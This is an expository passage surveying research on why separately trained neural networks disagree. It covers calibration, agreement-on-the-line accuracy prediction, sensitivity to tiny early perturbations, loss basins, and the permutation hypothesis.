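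Networks that fit their training labels exactly seem to roughly reproduce the distribution of those labels on new inputs. In one experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal changed half the labels in each CIFAR-10 class, moving 30% of the images to one wrong class and 20% to another. The trained network's predictions on new images had nearly the same proportions. The network is somewhat like a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. That classifier's answer is in effect a random draw from the labels found near the input, and so is the correct label of a new image. A second classifier with different training data makes another such draw, so the first disagrees with it about as often as with the correct label. The analogy fits less well when both networks learn from the same examples, which may be why they disagree somewhat less in that case.

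### Why one pair of runs is enough

The proof concerns averages over many runs, but Jiang and colleagues found that a single pair of runs usually gives nearly the same figure. They found this surprising and left it largely unexplained. It is probably because chance differences between runs are spread over thousands of images and mostly cancel out.

The best evidence for this comes from Jordan, who trained CIFAR-10 networks for 0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data, with 60,000 runs for each length. After 64 passes, the near-independence described earlier for two test images held throughout the test set, and only five pairs of images departed from it by more than two percentage points.

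If errors on different images are independent, the spread in accuracy between runs follows from simple arithmetic. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and n the number of test images. Then

variance of the error rate = (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ).

The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149. After four training passes, it predicts 0.22 points, but the measured value was 0.56, so briefly trained networks really differ in quality.

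Jordan used the small excess over the formula to estimate how much accuracy would vary between runs on an unlimited supply of test images. After 64 passes, the estimated standard deviation was only 0.033 points. Jordan also divided the test set in two and found that high scores were mostly luck, since the runs in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

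With two classes, calibration even predicts the spread without any repeated training. Two runs disagree on image i with probability 2eᵢ(1 − eᵢ), so the average of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) is half the disagreement rate. Under calibration that is half the error rate, which gives

variance of the error rate ≈ error rate / 2n.

For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test images, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. Jordan tested the formula on all 511 ways of sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it matched the measured spread almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). This fit is good indirect evidence for calibration, since the formula depends on it.

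Independence across images differs from independence between networks. Two two-class problems can have the same 10% error rate but different disagreement rates. In one, every image is equally hard, and each run independently has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, so two runs disagree on 18% of the images. In the other, every run gets the same 80% of the images right and independently has a 50% chance of getting each of the rest wrong, so two runs disagree on only 10%.

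In both problems, a run's errors on different images can be independent, and two runs' errors on any given image are independent because the runs use separate seeds. But when images vary in difficulty, as in the second problem, an error by one network is a sign that the image is hard, which raises the chance that the other network is also wrong from 10% to 50%. The formula from Fort's group overestimates disagreement because it assumes that all images are equally hard.

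Some kinds of training remain unstable to the end. Jordan trained two sizes of BERT, an early pretrained language model, 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated spread in true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. When training varies as much as it did for the larger version, the disagreement between a single pair of runs could give a misleading estimate of the error rate.

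### The objection that calibration needs labels

If disagreement equals error, one could estimate a network's accuracy on new data without labelling it. Kirsch and Gal object that this is circular. The equality depends on calibration, and checking calibration on the new data requires the correct labels, which anyone could use to measure the error directly. Jiang's group accept this point but suggest that calibration can be assumed when the new data resemble the training data.

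Kirsch and Gal also argue that the theorem is less deep than it looks. The average disagreement rate is the error rate the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true probabilities, so saying that it matches the actual error rate when the vote shares are correct is close to restating the assumption.

To test the calibration assumption, researchers trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration worsened as they included inputs with more disagreement, even on CIFAR-10, and was much worse on CINIC-10. The theoretical limit on the gap between error and disagreement is therefore weakest for the inputs where a warning matters most. The actual gap levelled off, however, and the error rate kept rising almost linearly with disagreement. Estimating error from disagreement worked better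 than calibration alone could explain, but this is not guaranteed.

Results are mixed when the test data come from a different source than the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of image and tested them on the others, using photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the error and disagreement rates were roughly equal except when training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, or training on sketches and testing on photographs.

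*Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement to guarantee a limit on a network's error rate without assuming calibration. It compares the network with a surrogate, a second model simple enough to have a proven limit on its own error rate. Whenever the network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so the network's error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the disagreement rate. If those are at most 8% and 5%, the network's error rate is at most 13%. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and it is useful only if there is a surrogate that is provably accurate and rarely disagrees with the network.

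### Predicting accuracy on shifted data

Even where disagreement no longer equals error, it may change predictably. Miller and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on data from a new source and found that the points often fall on a straight line. Drawing that line requires labels from the new source. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the agreement between pairs of networks, plotted the same way, usually falls on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

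The line has the form

Φ⁻¹(rate on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(rate on familiar data) + b,

where the rate is either accuracy or agreement. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28, which makes the points line up better. To use the method, one measures agreement for many pairs of networks on both sets of data, fits a and b, and applies the same line to each network's accuracy on familiar data.

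For CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected to imitate the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line had a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. This line predicts 81.4% accuracy on the new images for a network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The line through the actual accuracies, with a = 0.842 and b = −0.216, predicts 80.6%.

Baek's group compared the predictions with true accuracy for 50 networks on ImageNetV2 and at least 150 networks on each of the other data sets. Some of the results, using a refined version of the method, were:

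| New data | Fit of the agreement line (R²) | Average prediction error, line method | Average prediction error, raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 points | 5.98 points |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.993 | 2.06 points | 6.70 points |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 points | 8.99 points |
| Cancer tissue | 0.226 | 5.47 points | 6.79 points |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 points | 7.35 points |

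Raw agreement predicted accuracy poorly on all five data sets. But these collections mixed many architectures, so they are not a direct test of the equality for runs of one recipe. The line method worked well on the first three data sets and much less well on the cancer tissue and wildlife images, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line.

This partly answers Kirsch and Gal's objection, because a user can see without labels when the agreement points fail to form a line. But the prediction can be wrong even when the points form a good line. On CIFAR-10.2, another imitation of the CIFAR-10 test set, both lines fitted almost perfectly, but their slopes were 0.839 for agreement and 0.768 for accuracy, and predictions were off by 3.93 points on average. No established theory explains why the lines should match, and they matched only for neural networks. For random forests and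 other traditional classifiers, the agreement line had a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line.

### Large pretrained models

The networks in these studies were mostly trained from scratch. Many current systems instead start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data, and are then fine-tuned, meaning trained briefly on further data. Copies fine-tuned from the same model start with nearly the same weights, so they may not differ enough for the method to work.

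*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this on image and language models by varying one source of difference between copies at a time: the random starting weights of the last layer, the order of the training data, or which random 10% of the data each copy was trained on. Only different starting weights reliably produced matching lines. When the copies differed only in data order or data subset, they agreed nearly as often on new data as on familiar data, even though they were less accurate on the new data.

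The source of randomness mattered most when only the last layer was trained. For an image model tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the predicted accuracy was off by 15% of the true value with random last layers, 37% with different data orders and 36% with different data. The differences were smaller when fine-tuning changed all the weights. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that the source of randomness hardly matters in full-length training. The further the copies move from their common starting point, the less it matters what first separated them.

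Combining different foundation models also worked for language tasks. The experiments included eleven models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, the largest with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. With a varied collection of these models, the method's predictions were within about 7% of the true score on six shifted language data sets. The method failed for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, which is how people now use many language models, and the study did not test long written answers.

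Accuracy also varies more between runs of the same training procedure when the data are shifted. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on several data sets. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary validation images, 0.071 on ImageNetV2 and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. With that much variation on sketches, a group of 50 runs will typically include two whose accuracy differs by more than a point, although all 50 are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. Independent errors would average out over many images, so the errors on sketches can't be nearly independent, as they are on familiar data. Some runs must have learned something that helps or hurts on many sketches at once, but Jordan found no explanation for this.

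## How small differences early in training lead to different basins

Two training runs can start from almost the same weights, use the same images in the same order, and still produce different networks. An image's difficulty helps explain whether the networks disagree on it, but not how they became different. The networks diverge mostly early in training, and a barely measurable difference is enough to start the divergence.

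### A change of one bit

Summers and Dinneen trained their 14-layer CIFAR-10 network with every source of randomness fixed. They then trained it again in exactly the same way, except that they changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a computer can store in its usual 32-bit format. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. The two runs came apart within a few hundred steps:

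| Passes through the data | Accuracy of the two runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.74% and 25.56% | 0.18 points |
| 2 | 33.45% and 31.12% | 2.33 points |
| 3 | 41.27% and 30.85% | 10.42 points |
| 500 | 90.12% and 90.0% | about 0.1 points |

The gap in accuracy closed again because both networks learned the task, but their predictions stayed different. Across 100 runs, each with a one-bit change to a different weight, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied. For the small language model, the disagreement rate was 17.7% with one-bit changes and 17.4% with all sources varied. For an 18-layer network on ImageNet, the rates were 20.6% and 20.7%.

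Any change to even one weight therefore causes almost as much disagreement as drawing entirely new initial weights. Summers and Dinneen tried to make training less sensitive, but neither a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) nor a limit on the size of the gradients helped. Varying the number of training passes from 50 to 2,000 also made little difference.

### Why small differences grow

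A network with a single hidden unit can show how small early differences lead to different basins. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero at both a = b = 1 and a = b = −1.

Suppose one run starts at a = b = 0.001 and another at a = b = −0.001. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step at first multiplies both weights by about 1.2. The first run's weights approach 1 and the second's approach −1, so within about 50 steps, the difference in each weight grows from 0.002 to nearly 2. The loss is 1 at a = b = 0, halfway between the two solutions, so a barrier separates them.

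Kwok and colleagues give the general approximation behind this behaviour. Along a given direction in weight space, one training step changes a small difference δ between two runs to

δ_next ≈ (1 − ηh) δ,

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The difference shrinks if h lies between 0 and 2/η, as it does in a gentle valley. It grows if h is negative, as on top of a ridge, or if h is above 2/η, where the valley is so steep that each step overshoots the bottom. In the example, h is −2 near the starting points, which gives the factor of 1.2.

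A network with no hidden layer is a linear model, and its loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. Small differences should therefore not grow, provided that the learning rate is low enough. Summers and Dinneen confirmed this and also tested other simple networks. The table gives the average disagreement between two runs:

| Network and data | One-bit change | New initial weights | All sources |
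|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| One convolutional hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.5% | 12.7% |
| One fully connected hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| 14 layers, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.30% | 0.54% | 0.56% |

A fully connected layer links every unit to every input, while a convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole image. A single hidden layer was enough to make training unstable, but it did not always magnify a one-bit change to the full amount.

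Simpler experiments support this. In *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, Snapp and Shamir (2021) generated artificial data from 32 yes-or-no features and trained pairs of models on the same sequence of about 65 million examples. When both models had the same initial weights and training used no shuffling beyond small batches, rounding errors produced negligible differences between linear models but non-negligible ones between deep models with nonlinear hidden units. Even a hidden unit that passed on its input unchanged allowed pairs of models to reach different solutions, as in the example above. Linear models also gave different predictions when the shuffling was aggressive, but Snapp and Shamir attribute this to training that stopped at different points on the way to the same minimum.

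### Whether initial weights or data order matters more

Some studies find that it matters whether a difference comes from the initial weights or the data order, which wouldn't be the case if training magnified every difference fully.

In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli's group trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times per condition. On a CPU, two runs with different initial weights and data orders disagreed on 7.96% of the test images. Sharing the data order barely changed this, to 7.87%, while sharing the initial weights reduced it to 5.74%. On GPUs, runs that shared both still disagreed on 3.7%, because rounding made their weights diverge within 100 steps. Rounding alone produced less than half of the usual disagreement here, but nearly all of it in Summers and Dinneen's experiments.

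Fort and colleagues also found that initial weights mattered most. Data order added to the disagreement, and it added more at higher learning rates.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds each, on five tasks that included image classification, language and the binding of peptides to immune molecules. Changing the initial weights caused about as much variance in the final score as changing the data order, and generally less than half as much as drawing a new sample of training data. Jordan attributes a stronger conclusion to them, that the ranking of initial weights and data order is reversed.

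*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) compared two sources of randomness in BERT, the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training data. It fine-tuned the model with every combination of seeds for the two, then averaged the results for each seed to show how much each source contributes. According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), the study found that both contribute equally to differences in performance on new data.

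The studies conflict partly because the last two measured overall scores, not individual predictions. If errors on different images are nearly independent, as Jordan found, the spread in accuracy depends on how many images are uncertain and is little help in identifying what first made the runs differ.

Extreme sensitivity to small differences helps reconcile the studies that counted disagreements. Training can make two runs only about as different as two completely independent runs. If it amplifies every difference to that limit, all sources of randomness cause about the same amount of disagreement. If it doesn't, larger and earlier differences cause more disagreement. New initial weights create a large difference before the first step, and in the network with one convolutional hidden layer they caused twice as much disagreement as a one-bit change. Bhojanapalli's training recipe probably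 fell somewhere between these two cases.

It is less clear which part of the training recipe determines this. Fort's result makes the learning rate an obvious candidate, but when Summers and Dinneen cut theirs to a quarter, varying the data order still produced almost the same disagreement as varying the initial weights (11.6% and 11.7%, respectively).

### When runs settle on a basin

Unlike these comparisons, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) examines the loss landscape to find when in training a run's basin is determined. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and different random augmentation. They then measured the barrier between the two finished networks at 30 points on the line connecting them, using the error rate instead of the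 loss, and counted the copies as sharing a basin if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

When they made the copies before the first training step, the error rate on the line rose to the level of random guessing. The only exception was a small network for handwritten digits, where it rose by less than a point. Identical initial weights were therefore not enough to bring two runs to the same basin. But copies made slightly later did end up in one:

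| Network and data | Training completed before the split | Test error at the split | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| 16-layer VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| 50-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 33% | 22% |

ResNet, VGG and Inception are common designs for image classifiers. The table gives the earliest tested split after which the test error no longer rose noticeably on the line. When error was measured on the training images instead, the ImageNet networks reached this point later, and Inception-v3 did not reach it within the range tested.

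In the two CIFAR-10 networks, copies made later in training share a basin even when they have as much time to drift apart as earlier copies. Frankle and colleagues gave each copy a full-length training run after the split, with the learning rate reset to its starting value, and the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

When they settled into a basin, both CIFAR-10 networks were still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones. The copies of each network continued to move apart after that, and their final distance from each other was more than half the distance a network travels during all of training, so a basin in this sense can be very wide.

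These results seem to conflict with another of Summers and Dinneen's experiments, in which they trained 100 networks identically for a certain number of passes before letting the randomness differ. When they did this after 50 of the 500 passes, final accuracy varied almost as much as when the randomness differed from the start, even though Frankle's ResNet had settled by 3% of the way through training. The two experiments used different training recipes, but they also measured different things. Runs that share a basin can still make different predictions, and Frankle's CIFAR-10 copies disagreed on about as many images with a barrier between them as without one.

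### A single perturbation

In Frankle's experiment, the copies receive different randomness at every step after the split. A barrier could come from the first few steps, or from thousands of small differences that build up over time. Kwok and colleagues separated these possibilities by disturbing a run only once:

1. Train a network until a chosen step.
2. Make two copies and add a small change to the weights of one.
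3. Train both to the end with exactly the same data order, augmentation and arithmetic.
4. Measure the loss barrier between the finished networks, using 11 evenly spaced points on the line.

Without the single perturbation, the copies ended up identical, so any barrier between them must result from it. Kwok's group measured the perturbation's size relative to the network's initial weights. Its direction either imitated an extra training step on a random batch of images or was random, with larger changes in layers that have larger initial weights.

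In a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, perturbing the weights by 0.01% before the first training step led to a large barrier. Perturbing just one weight was enough, although this disturbed the network much less than ordinary rounding on graphics processors does. Both kinds of perturbation direction produced large barriers at this stage, so the cause lies more in the state of the untrained network than in the particular change.

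Sensitivity then dropped quickly. Perturbations applied after 0.5% of training (125 of 25,000 steps, or about a third of the first pass through the data) produced much smaller barriers. After half of training, only a perturbation of 10% still caused any barrier. The 20-layer networks in Frankle's experiment took longer to settle, as expected, because fresh randomness at every step should separate two copies at least as much as a single change does. When Kwok and colleagues ran Frankle's procedure alongside their own, Frankle's produced larger barriers.

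Some changes to the recipe made training more stable. Training starts with a warm-up phase, in which the learning rate gradually rises and the steps are small. Extending this phase from 2% to 20% of training reduced the barriers. A wider network with fewer layers and about the same number of weights was more stable than any other variant. Combining the two changes worked better than either alone, but perturbing the untrained network still produced barriers.

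Kwok's group suggest that width helps because very wide networks train almost like linear models, in which small differences don't grow. Summers and Dinneen's results only partly support this. When they widened their network from one eighth to eight times its normal width, disagreement fell from 40.8% to 3.8%, but wider networks are also more accurate, which itself reduces disagreement. Even in the widest network, a one-bit change still caused as much disagreement as all sources of randomness together.

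The effect of batch size is unclear. Kwok and colleagues report in their main text that quadrupling it to 512 images made training more stable, but in an appendix that larger batches led to higher barriers. They also trained with the larger batches for only 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Their main text and appendix also conflict on weight decay, which keeps weights small. Their results for the Adam optimizer are consistent, and show less stability than with plain gradient steps.

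### Why the growth is not exponential

If each step multiplied the difference between two runs by a similar factor, the difference would grow exponentially, and the final distance between the runs would be proportional to the original perturbation. This is the standard theory of how small disturbances grow in chaotic systems such as the weather, and it is the origin of the term "butterfly effect."

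Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights of two runs nor the barrier between them grew exponentially over training. The growth curves for perturbations of different sizes were almost indistinguishable. In one of their experiments with pretrained networks, a perturbation of 0.001% led to a final distance of 39.4, while a perturbation of 1%, a thousand times as large, led to a distance of 40.4, only about 3% larger.

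The two-weight example suggests why. If the runs start at 0.000001 and −0.000001 instead of 0.001 and −0.001, they need about 38 more steps to separate, but they still end up near 1 and −1. The approximation (1 − ηh)δ applies only while the difference is small. Once the runs are on different slopes, the shape of the landscape determines how far apart they finish. A short burst of exponential growth in the first steps would be consistent with this, but Kwok's group leave the cause of the growth rates open.

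### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Pretrained networks begin fine-tuning with weights that already work well for another task, so one would expect them to be past the sensitive phase, and small image classifiers mostly are. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and vice versa. After full pretraining, perturbations of up to 1% produced barriers of at most about 0.01 in either direction. Networks pretrained for only 0.24% of the full length behaved much more like untrained ones.

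The choice of tasks also affected stability. Networks that learned the 100 classes first were more stable than those that learned the ten classes first.

Longer pretraining did not always lower the barriers for language models. Kwok's group took versions of BERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tuned them on five language tasks. The version with the longest pretraining had the highest barriers on two of the tasks: deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The group also fine-tuned versions of OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. These versions had been pretrained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the later ones tended to have higher barriers.

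The researchers suspect that very long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. As support, they note that before fine-tuning, the longest-trained BERT was less accurate on the two tasks than the earlier versions. But all these accuracies were between 44% and 54% on two-choice questions, about what guessing would give. After fine-tuning, the same version was the most accurate on both tasks, despite its lower stability.

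Vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, show that this is not just a difference between images and language. Four models fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 all had higher barriers after larger or earlier perturbations. The one with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as another model of the same size without that extra training. Each fine-tuning result is an average over only two runs, so small differences between models mean little.

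Among CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from scratch, runs that ended further apart in weight space had higher barriers between them, but fine-tuned BERT models showed little or no such relationship.

### Larger language models

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tests for the same sensitivity during language model pretraining by making a tiny change to a partly trained model and continuing training for a short time. A change of size 0.00001 at step 2,000 altered the model's answers to 28 of 200 questions about everyday physical situations, but accuracy stayed at exactly 56.0%. Each question has two possible answers, so 14 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right.

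An accuracy of 56% is only a little better than guessing, and many of these answers were probably close calls that could easily flip. But the same change at step 4,000 altered none of the 200 answers, so the timing mattered. Sensitivity varied sevenfold during training and was highest in short windows that recurred across seeds and model sizes. The loss fell smoothly throughout, so an ordinary loss curve doesn't show these windows.

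Runs with different seeds may also become more alike again. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of such runs. After an initial uniform phase, the predictions rapidly became more similar, then rapidly moved apart, and finally reconverged slowly. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Convergence was also less reliable for rare tokens than for frequent ones. The study compared predictions, not positions in the loss landscape, so the runs could have become more alike without entering the same basin.

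Fully trained models retain some traces of their random seed. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites one study in which repeated pretraining gave broadly stable results with a few clear outliers, and another that detected seed-specific patterns in the finished model.

The seed can determine whether training succeeds. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), four runs on data with deliberately added noise differed only in their seeds, and two of them diverged, meaning that the loss rose sharply and stayed high. On clean data, none of 20 seeds led to divergence at any model size tested, so divergence is much rarer than disagreement between successful runs.

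### Low-loss paths between basins

A barrier between two networks shows only that the loss rises along the straight line between them, so a basin need not be enclosed on all sides. In 2018, as Fort and colleagues recount, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently found continuous curved paths between separately trained networks along which the loss stayed low. Such paths had been found for every pair tested by then.

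Fort's group used a simplified method to build a low-loss path between two networks trained on CIFAR-10. They took points on the straight line between the networks, trained each one until its loss was low, and then joined the results. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along this path.

Extra hidden units can open such paths. In the example with weights a and b, no low-loss path leads from a = b = 1 to a = b = −1, because the product ab would have to pass through zero. With a second hidden unit, whose weights are c and d, the network multiplies its input by ab + cd. Starting from a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, a and b can fall to 0 while c and d rise to 1, at rates that keep ab + cd equal to 1. Then a and b can continue to −1 while c and d return to 0, again keeping the sum at 1. The loss is zero along this entire path, although the straight line between the same end points still crosses a barrier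 of height 1. Real networks have far more hidden units and therefore many more possible detours.

The example also shows that basins don't always have sharp edges. With one hidden unit, a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5 are both perfect solutions, and the loss along the straight line between them rises to only 0.016. Along the line from a = b = 1 to a = 10, b = 0.1, it rises to 4.1, although all three solutions lie on a continuous curve of zero loss. Whether two networks share a basin therefore depends on how large a rise one tolerates, such as the 2 percentage points in Frankle's experiments.

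Kwok and colleagues cite later work suggesting that curved paths may connect most or even all solutions, so they rely only on straight lines. A barrier on the straight line between two networks means that averaging their weights produces a bad network, but a low-loss curved path may still connect them. Networks along a path of constant loss aren't necessarily interchangeable, since the predictions in Fort's experiment changed along the path even though the accuracy did not.

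## Whether different basins mean different predictions

Runs that start from different random weights usually finish with a loss barrier between them. However, networks separated by a barrier don't always make clearly different predictions, and networks with no barrier between them don't always make nearly the same ones. This counts against the popular account, in which the barrier is why the runs disagree.

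### Independent runs and samples around one solution

The main evidence for the account comes from Fort and colleagues, who compared networks from separate training runs with networks close to a single solution. On CIFAR-10, they trained two plain convolutional networks, which reached test accuracies of 64% and 71%, and a 20-layer ResNet, which reached 90%. They repeated some comparisons with the same ResNet on CIFAR-100 and with a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

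They compared the weights of two networks by cosine similarity:

cos(θ₁, θ₂) = (θ₁ · θ₂) / (|θ₁| |θ₂|).

The dot product θ₁ · θ₂ multiplies each weight of one network by the matching weight of the other and adds up the results, and |θ| is the length of a weight vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Snapshots from a single run had similar weights and gave similar predictions. Finished networks from different random starts had a cosine similarity close to 0, and their predictions disagreed much more. All pairs of runs were about equally dissimilar, so there was no sign that some starts led to the same solution.

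Fort's group then took a finished network and sampled others around it in four ways:

- **Random directions:** move away from the solution in a randomly chosen direction.
- **Dropout:** switch off random hidden units.
- **Diagonal Gaussian:** measure how much each weight fluctuated late in training, and draw a new value for it from a normal distribution with that mean and spread.
- **Low-rank Gaussian:** do the same along the few directions in which the weights varied most together.

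Many practical Bayesian neural networks get the variety in their predictions in a similar way, from the neighbourhood of one solution.

Any network will disagree with the original if one damages it enough, so disagreement alone is a poor measure of useful variety. For this reason, Fort and colleagues plotted each sampled network's accuracy a against its disagreement with the original, divided by its own error rate 1 − a. They added two reference curves. The upper one is the rate for uncorrelated predictions from the earlier formula. The lower one shows what happens if one simply changes some of the original's labels at random:

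disagreement rate = (C − 1)(a* − a) / (Ca* − 1),

where a* is the original's accuracy and C is the number of classes. If the original has 90% accuracy on ten classes and the sampled network has 85%, the lower curve gives a disagreement rate of 5.6% and the upper one 23.3%. A sampled network that disagrees on 6% of the images is therefore little more than a damaged copy, while one that disagrees on 15% has found a substantially different solution of similar quality.

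Independent runs offered a better combination of accuracy and disagreement than any of the four sampling methods. Their advantage was larger on harder data and with more powerful networks.

The difference was also large on out-of-distribution inputs. Fort's group tested CIFAR-10 networks of the 71% design on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. For each method, they drew five networks and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the networks' probabilities were from the average of the five. Their formula matches the mutual-information score except for a constant factor.

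| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Independent runs were about two and a half times as diverse as the best alternative. Combining the two approaches by averaging samples around each ensemble member improved the results further.

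These experiments establish that independent runs differ more than samples around one solution, but not that basins are the reason. Each independent run has its own initial weights and data order, and goes through all of training separately. Networks sampled around a finished solution come from the same training run, usually with no further training. Testing whether the barrier itself matters requires networks that make the same predictions despite a barrier between them, or separately trained networks with no barrier between them.

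### Swapping two hidden units

A network with two hidden units is enough to show that a barrier need not mean different predictions. Suppose it computes relu(x) − relu(−x), where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For an input of 3, the result is 3 − 0 = 3, and for −3 it is 0 − 3 = −3, so the network always returns its input. Swapping the two hidden units changes the weights but not the function:

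| Weights | Unit 1, in and out | Unit 2, in and out | Output for input x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 | x |
| Swapped | −1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | x |
| Average of the two | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

A quarter of the way along the straight line between the two networks' weights, the output has shrunk to 0.25x, and at the midpoint it is 0 for every input. If the task is to return x, a large loss barrier separates the two networks, even though they make the same prediction for every input. Their weight vectors point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1.

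The near-zero similarity between real runs is equally weak evidence. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and a trained network would typically be nearly perpendicular to a copy of itself with its hidden units shuffled. This problem doesn't affect the disagreement that Fort and colleagues measured. However, a barrier alone doesn't show how much two networks disagree.

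Real networks have enormous numbers of such copies, because a layer with n hidden units can be ordered in n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 equivalent orders for a network with three layers of 512 units and about 10^55109 for a 50-layer ResNet. Two runs have practically no chance of arriving at the same order, so we would expect a barrier between them even if both learned exactly the same function.

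### The permutation hypothesis

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues proposed that differences in the order of hidden units account for all of these barriers. Under their permutation hypothesis, reordering one trained network's hidden units can remove almost all of the barrier on the straight line to another. All runs would then lie in a single basin, apart from the order of their units. *REPAIR* (2022) states the hypothesis formally, for sufficiently wide networks and only for solutions that ordinary training is likely to reach.

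*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering, from a strong form, in which a single reordering of each network works for every pair. Only the strong form would put a whole ensemble into one basin. The hypothesis as originally worded uses the same reordering of network A for every partner, so the reordered A has a low-loss straight line to both B and C. Oddly, this means that two low-loss straight segments connect B and C through A, even though neither B nor C has been reordered.

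To test the hypothesis, one has to find a suitable order among an astronomical number of possibilities. Ainsworth and colleagues developed three methods:

1. **Activation matching** feeds the same images to both networks and pairs the units that respond most similarly.
2. **Weight matching** pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights. Because the best order in one layer depends on the order in its neighbours, the algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes. It needs no data and takes seconds to a few minutes.
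3. **Learned matching** searches for the order that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint. It worked best but was by far the slowest.

On handwritten digits, all three removed the barrier. Weight matching also removed it between two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, which no one had done before, but only when the networks were much wider than usual (32 times the normal width, according to *Do We Really Need Permutations?*). A barrier remained at normal width, and the best result on ImageNet reduced the barrier by 67%. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) also notes that barriers remain between narrower networks after weight matching.

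These failures don't refute the hypothesis, because there may be a better reordering of the neurons that the algorithms didn't find. Ainsworth's group constructed a counterexample with solutions that no reordering can connect, but ordinary training doesn't produce those solutions. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on which solutions training tends to find, not on the network's design alone.

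The type of network also matters. Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, used activation matching on fully connected networks and eliminated the barrier when the networks were wide enough. They then applied the neuron order found after training to the same two networks before training, when their weights were still random. The average of these untrained networks classified pictures of clothing well above chance. Ainsworth and colleagues had found no such connection early in training, but they had matched the neurons at that stage instead of using the order from the trained networks.

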